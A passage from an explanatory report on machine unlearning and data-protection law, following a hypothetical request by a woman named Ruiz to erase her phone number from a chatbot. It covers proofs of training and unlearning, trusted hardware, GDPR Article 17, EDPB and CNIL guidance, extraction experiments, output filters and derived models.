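| Training | about 4 min 32 s | about 1 min 36 s |
| Removal by retraining | 4 min 58 s | 1 min 48 s |
| Removal by subtracting the recorded updates | 2 min 18 s | 49 s |
| Removal by gradient ascent | 53 s | 20 s |

Proving the training of a very small neural network took 24 minutes. Among newer systems, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proposes more efficient proofs of training for large language models, and *ZK-APEX* (2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to approximate unlearning. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) ties proofs of fine-tuning to records of where the data came from, and notes that if data were removed later, the provider would have to update or withdraw the earlier proofs.

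Forging remains a concern because a proof that a program ran on certain batches does not show how the owner chose them. Thudi and colleagues suggest restricting where the data may come from. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proves retraining from scratch and is designed to resist forgery. Even a flawless proof does not prevent attacks that compare the old and new versions of the model. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) lists these attacks among the open problems.

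Secure hardware is a less demanding option. A *trusted execution environment* is a part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted, so that not even the machine's operator can read or alter what happens inside. The chip signs a report containing a hash of the software it has loaded, and an outsider can check the signature against the manufacturer's key. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out that this evidence is only as good as the manufacturer's system. The hash identifies the program but doesn't show that it is sound, so, as *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains, outsiders also need reason to trust everything that runs inside.

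Most such environments run on ordinary processors, and training large models entirely inside them is often impractical, according to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026). Its design runs the heavy calculations on fast but untrusted graphics chips, and the secure environment recomputes a random sample of the results. Sampling is more likely to catch widespread cheating than a single false step. If the environment checks 1% of the steps, it has a 63% chance of catching at least one of 100 false steps, but only a 1% chance of catching a lone false step. According to *PAL\*M* (2026), some newer graphics chips, such as NVIDIA's H100, have their own secure environments. These may reduce the need for such compromises.

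All these systems prove that a program ran, so what a proof guarantees depends on the program. A proof of retraining, together with a proof that the Ruiz page was absent from the data, establishes that the new model learned nothing from that page. A proof of GA establishes that the provider raised the loss on the page for a stated number of steps. GA was the quickest removal method to prove in Eisenhofer and colleagues' tests, but no theorem relates the resulting model to a retrained one. The proof would be valid even if the number were still in the weights.

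## Erasure of personal data under data protection law

A proof that a developer ran a certain procedure helps Ana Ruiz only if that procedure satisfies the law. The GDPR places its duties on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. For a chatbot's training data, this is usually the developer. Under Article 17, people can require a controller to erase their data without undue delay on any of six grounds:

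- The controller no longer needs the data for the purpose for which it collected them.
- The person withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal basis.
- The person objects, and the controller has no overriding reason to continue.
- The controller processed the data unlawfully.
- Another law requires the controller to erase the data.
- An online service collected the data from a child.

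Private developers who train on web pages often rely on *legitimate interests*, a legal basis that doesn't require consent but does require the developer to weigh its own interests against those of the people whose data it uses. Those people can object for reasons arising from their own situation. Ruiz might object because strangers keep calling her. The developer must then stop using her number, and erase it if she asks, unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

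Article 17 does not apply to data that the controller needs to exercise freedom of expression and information, meet a legal obligation, carry out a public task, protect public health, or pursue or defend legal claims. Archives, researchers and statisticians can also keep data if erasure would seriously impair their work. Under Article 12, a controller can refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive. Otherwise it has one month to respond, and can take two more if the request is complex or it has many requests to handle.

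### When a model itself contains personal data

The developer can delete the Ruiz page from its stored training data as it would from any database. Article 17 applies to the trained model only if the model itself contains personal data. At Ireland's request, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addressed this question in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

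Some models exist to provide personal data about the people in their training data, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice. These are never anonymous. In other models, personal data may still remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and authorities have to judge each case. A model counts as anonymous, and so falls outside the GDPR, only if both of these are very unlikely for every person in the training data:

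1. Someone extracts that person's data directly from the model.
2. Someone obtains the data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident.

Authorities have to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify a person. Whether a means is reasonably likely to be used depends on its cost, the time it takes, the available technology and what other information people have. Authorities may expect more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only a company's employees can use.

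The EDPB's test protects individuals better than most benchmarks do. An unlearned model can pass TOFU's largest task while keeping everything it learned about one author. Under the EDPB's test, the model would not be anonymous if someone could obtain a real person's details from it with reasonable effort.

Replacing true data with false data is not a safe way to avoid the test either. The opinion recognises that personal data obtained from a model may be inaccurate, and the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation, apply the GDPR's accuracy principle to a model's output. If a developer used AltPO, or ROME with a false target, to replace Ruiz's phone number with a made-up one, the model's output about her would be false, and a stranger might receive calls meant for her.

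The developer has to show that its model is anonymous. According to the EDPB, passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence only that the model resists those attacks. If the developer's documents do not convince an authority that it took effective measures, the authority can find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

Itxaso Dominguez de Olazabal of the digital rights group EDRi told Euronews (2024) that such a fine distinction was unrealistic. She also warned that giving national authorities so much discretion could make enforcement inconsistent.

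The EDPB (2026) has since drafted general guidelines on anonymisation. Their three criteria are that nobody can isolate a person's record, link it to other data, or infer information about the person. The law firm Freshfields notes that the third criterion covers generative models that leak training data when queried. Data that fail a criterion are not automatically personal. Under the draft, the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with them (Sidley, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026). A company that hosts a model but has never seen its training data might therefore be in a different position from the developer.

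If a developer trained a model unlawfully, authorities can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase the unlawfully used part of the dataset. If that is impossible, they can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model. The order must be proportionate, so they may consider the risks to people, the gravity of the violation, the amount of data, and whether a remedy such as retraining is feasible. Authorities can order erasure even if nobody has asked for it. Deleting an entire model is therefore a possible penalty for unlawful training, but it is not the normal response to a single request like Ruiz's.

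### Finding what the model knows about her

Suppose Ruiz asks a chatbot's developer to erase her number. *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from the French regulator CNIL, describes how the developer could look for it. If the developer still has the training data, it can search that data first. Searching a very large text collection by keyword is difficult, so CNIL suggests that the developer ask people for the addresses of the relevant web pages and keep an index of the addresses it collected text from. The GDPR does not require developers to keep every address.

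Finding her page in the training data does not show that the model memorised it. CNIL recommends that developers also query the model with a prepared list of prompts and let people submit prompts that seem to reveal their data. The developer then has to work out where an answer came from. The model may have produced a number by chance, or the chatbot may have found it through a web search, as ChatGPT apparently did with Novak's address. If the number came from a database that another company had connected to the model, Ruiz would have to ask that company to remove it.

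Even if none of the prompts produces the number, the developer can't be sure that the model hasn't memorised it. CNIL recommends telling the person this.

A developer might also try to avoid the search by relying on Article 11 of the GDPR, which says that a controller that does not need to identify people for its own purposes does not have to collect or keep extra information just to handle their requests. If the controller can show that it cannot identify someone, it does not have to comply with that person's erasure request unless they supply the information needed to identify them. CNIL accepts that developers generally cannot find everything a model has memorised about a particular person without such help.

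Grasshoff and colleagues warn that a broad reading of Article 11 could become a loophole for refusing requests. They also acknowledge that attacking a model to find one person's data may expose other people's. Ruiz has given the developer her name and number to look for, so the developer would have a weak case for relying on Article 11.

### Choosing the forget set

The search might find the number on the software project's page, on two copies of it, in a mailing-list archive, and in a directory of twelve maintainers. If the forget set includes the whole directory, the method will also act on eleven other people's details. If it includes only Ruiz's line, the model may keep enough information about her employer and office for someone to work out how to reach her.

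Article 17 covers a person's data wherever they occur, while unlearning methods and benchmarks work with a list of examples, so even exact unlearning can miss some of the data. If a person's number appears on six pages and the developer finds only five, retraining without those five removes the forget set perfectly but may leave the number in the model. Shrishak therefore says that erasure requires careful selection of the data and records of where they came from, but that these are not sufficient on their own.

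The developer also has to keep a copy of the number while handling the request, because GA needs the text to train against and anyone testing the result needs to know what to look for. CNIL states that developers may use information supplied for a request only to handle that request.

### Running a method and showing the result

Each of the four methods would leave something unresolved:

| Method | What would remain uncertain |
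|---|---|
| GA | when to stop |
| NPO | whether the number comes back with different wording, a follow-up question or lower-precision weights |
| RMU | how to target one number in ordinary text, and whether someone could undo the change to the activations |
| ROME | whether other layers, another description of her or the reverse question still lead to the number |

The developer would have to rule out different ways of obtaining the number depending on how people can use the model. If they can only send it questions, rewording a question and asking it repeatedly are clearly reasonable means. If they can download the weights, further training is probably a reasonable means too, since people routinely fine-tune such models, and 60 examples were enough to reverse NPO in one experiment. Storing the weights at lower precision could bring the number back by accident, and the EDPB's test also covers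 accidental recovery.

### Effects on other people's data

Even retraining can protect the person who asked while exposing somebody else. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, studied this mainly with GPT-2 XL. They took a set of Wikipedia passages and inserted email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of a former energy company's emails. Each address appeared only once. They fine-tuned the model on this text and then proceeded as follows:

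1. They gave the model 25,000 short prompts taken at random from web pages, had it always choose the most probable next token, and collected every training address in its output.
2. They removed those addresses from the data and fine-tuned the base model again.
3. They gave the new model the same prompts.

The new model stopped producing the addresses the researchers had removed but produced others that the first model had not. It took four rounds of removal and retraining before the prompts yielded no more addresses. People would not request erasure in the order an attacker finds them, so the researchers also removed a random 10% of the addresses, which exposed new ones too.

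To rule out chance differences between training runs, Borkar and colleagues trained five more models without removing anything. For both kinds of removal, the models trained after a removal revealed more distinct addresses than these controls in all five comparisons.

The newly exposed addresses were probably already close to extractable in the first model, which predicted them more easily than addresses that none of the models ever revealed. A more persistent attacker might therefore have extracted them from that model too.

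A developer that retrains a commercial model may also add new pages, which can have a larger effect. When Borkar and colleagues doubled the number of addresses in the training data and sampled the model's output, the number they could extract rose from 57 to 283. Some of the increase came from addresses that had been in the data all along. From one group of these, the researchers extracted more than seven times as many after they had added all the others.

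Continued training had a similar effect. Across 30 saved models and five runs, 177 addresses became extractable only some time after the model had trained on them. When the researchers repeated the relevant training without text that overlapped with the names in those addresses, only 10 of them became extractable. Training on pages about another Ana could likewise make Ruiz's address easier to extract.

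These experiments used short fine-tuning runs and only email addresses, and the researchers left approximate unlearning for future work. They therefore don't show whether GA, NPO, RMU or ROME would expose other people in the same way. But a model is anonymous only if extraction is very unlikely for everyone in the training data, so after a removal a developer would have to check whether other people's data can be extracted, as well as Ruiz's.

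### Whether anything short of retraining is enough

Juliussen, Rui and Johansen (2023) argue in *Algorithms that forget* that Article 17 provides a legal basis for requesting full retraining, which they call the only current unlearning method with a theoretically proven guarantee (quoted in Grasshoff and colleagues). SISA and certified unlearning also have proven guarantees, but neither helps much with a large language model that a developer has already trained in the usual way, so the argument largely holds for today's chatbots.

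Shrishak's report for the EDPB supports the technical part of this argument. He finds that approximate methods lack strong guarantees and that membership inference is an unreliable test of them. He also describes a way to avoid retraining for every request. A developer that trained its model with differential privacy could erase each person's data from the stored dataset immediately and replace the model once enough requests had accumulated. He considers it safest to train only on fully anonymised data, which would avoid the duty to erase. The report gives his own views, not necessarily the EDPB's.

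CNIL also considers retraining the most effective method, but accepts that it can cost too much. A developer may weigh the expense and practical difficulty against the sensitivity of the data and the harm that disclosure could cause. CNIL gives two examples:

- A public figure asks to be erased from a large language model that correctly informs users about public figures' roles. Retraining would be very expensive, so the developer can in principle refuse.
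- A model built for insurers reveals the financial settlement of a person's claim. The developer must in principle offer a solution.

Grasshoff and colleagues quote the first example as evidence that high costs may justify refusal. But the example also involves accurate information about someone's public role, so it doesn't show that cost alone is enough. Ruiz's case falls between the two examples because she is a private person but published the number herself. Retraining a chatbot would be as expensive for her request as for a politician's.

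When retraining would be disproportionate, CNIL recommends filtering the system's output, provided the developer can show that users can't get around the filter. It prefers general rules that detect and mask personal data over a blacklist of people who have made requests, because a blacklist can reveal who is on it. In Ruiz's case, such a rule might mask all private telephone numbers. A filter can also suppress the data until the next planned retraining, when the developer can handle many requests at once. CNIL warns that if unlearning improves, developers may have to grant requests they can refuse today.

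The EDPB's draft on web scraping takes a similar approach to especially sensitive data, such as information about health or political opinions. If a model reveals such data, the developer should act immediately, for example by strengthening the model's filters, and consider unlearning in the longer term. Under the draft, unlearning could become an alternative to filters or retraining if algorithms can "guarantee deletion of specific data from a model". GA, NPO, RMU and ROME do not guarantee this, so on this reading a developer could use them alongside a filter but not instead of one.

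*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper et al., 2024) distinguishes between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the output. A filter may keep a chatbot from giving out Ruiz's number while the weights still contain it, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter. A retrained model may no longer contain the number but can still repeat it if a user pastes her page into the prompt. The word "erasure" in Article 17 suggests removal, but a filter would do more to stop the calls. Ruiz has reason to ask for a filter now and for removal when the developer next retrains the model.

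In *Forget Me Not?* (2026), Hutson, Whitney and Conrad propose a similar combination, with exact or certified unlearning for legally significant requests, filters for everyday protection, and stronger remedies for more serious harm. They also point out that even a model that meets a technical standard for forgetting may retain traces that affect how it represents a person.

### Copies and derived models

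Changing the developer's own model does not change the copies that others hold. Grasshoff and colleagues distinguish three situations:

| How others get the model | What the developer must do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| They use it as an online service | update its own copy | the update itself |
| Known organisations receive the weights | tell each of them about the erasure, unless this is impossible or disproportionately difficult (Article 19) | sending out many gigabytes each time |
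| Anyone can download the weights | take reasonable steps to inform other controllers (Article 17(2)) | nobody knows who has a copy |

In the second situation, CNIL expects the developer to supply an updated model and, if necessary, require its customers by contract to use it. Contracts are little use in the third situation. People have downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times, and a developer can't force any of them to delete an old version. Anyone who keeps an old version can also compare it with the new one to find out what the developer removed.

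Many recipients adapt a model by fine-tuning it or combining it with others, then pass on the result. Grasshoff and colleagues call these derived models "models in the dark", because the people whose data they contain usually don't know the models exist. Companies in the chain often know only their immediate suppliers and customers. If Ruiz complains to the company whose chatbot gave out her number, it may correct its own model while the original and all the other models derived from it still contain the number. If she complains to the original developer, it may not know who built on its work.

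Updating the original model doesn't repair the models derived from it either. Their owners would have to repeat their fine-tuning on the new version, or run an unlearning method and test the result themselves. Grasshoff and colleagues suggest an update mechanism like the one for ordinary software, but know of no established way to reduce the amount of data to send. ROME's updates would be small, since its change to a matrix consists of one column and one row. But sending these to every recipient would give them the means to identify the person whose data the developer wanted to delete.

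According to the EDPB, companies that use somebody else's model should check whether its developer obtained the training data lawfully, particularly if an authority or court has already found a violation. The more risk their use of the model creates for people in the training data, the more thorough this check should be.

### Proposed changes in the EU, and California's law

The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. *The Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, describes a narrower definition of personal data, under which information would not be personal data for an organisation that has no reasonable means of identifying the person concerned. A company running somebody else's model could then argue more easily that it has no personal data to erase.

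France and Poland welcomed a compromise text from the Council of the EU that dropped this change, according to government comments from March 2026 published in Table.Media's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026). France wants to keep the current definition as the EU's Court of Justice has recently interpreted it. The court already considers what each organisation can do with the data, so the company might be able to make a similar argument without the amendment.

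The Commission also proposed a new Article 88c, which would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interests to train AI. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* lists the accompanying safeguards, including an unconditional right for individuals to object. At present, a developer with compelling reasons can reject Ruiz's objection. An unconditional right would end that defence, but her number would still be just as hard to remove from a model that has already learned it.

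In the United States, the California Consumer Privacy Act lets people ask businesses to delete personal information collected from them. A 2024 amendment, Assembly Bill 1008, clarified that personal information can exist in AI systems that can output it. But the Act excludes much of the information that people make public themselves, so it might not cover a number that Ruiz had posted on a project's website.
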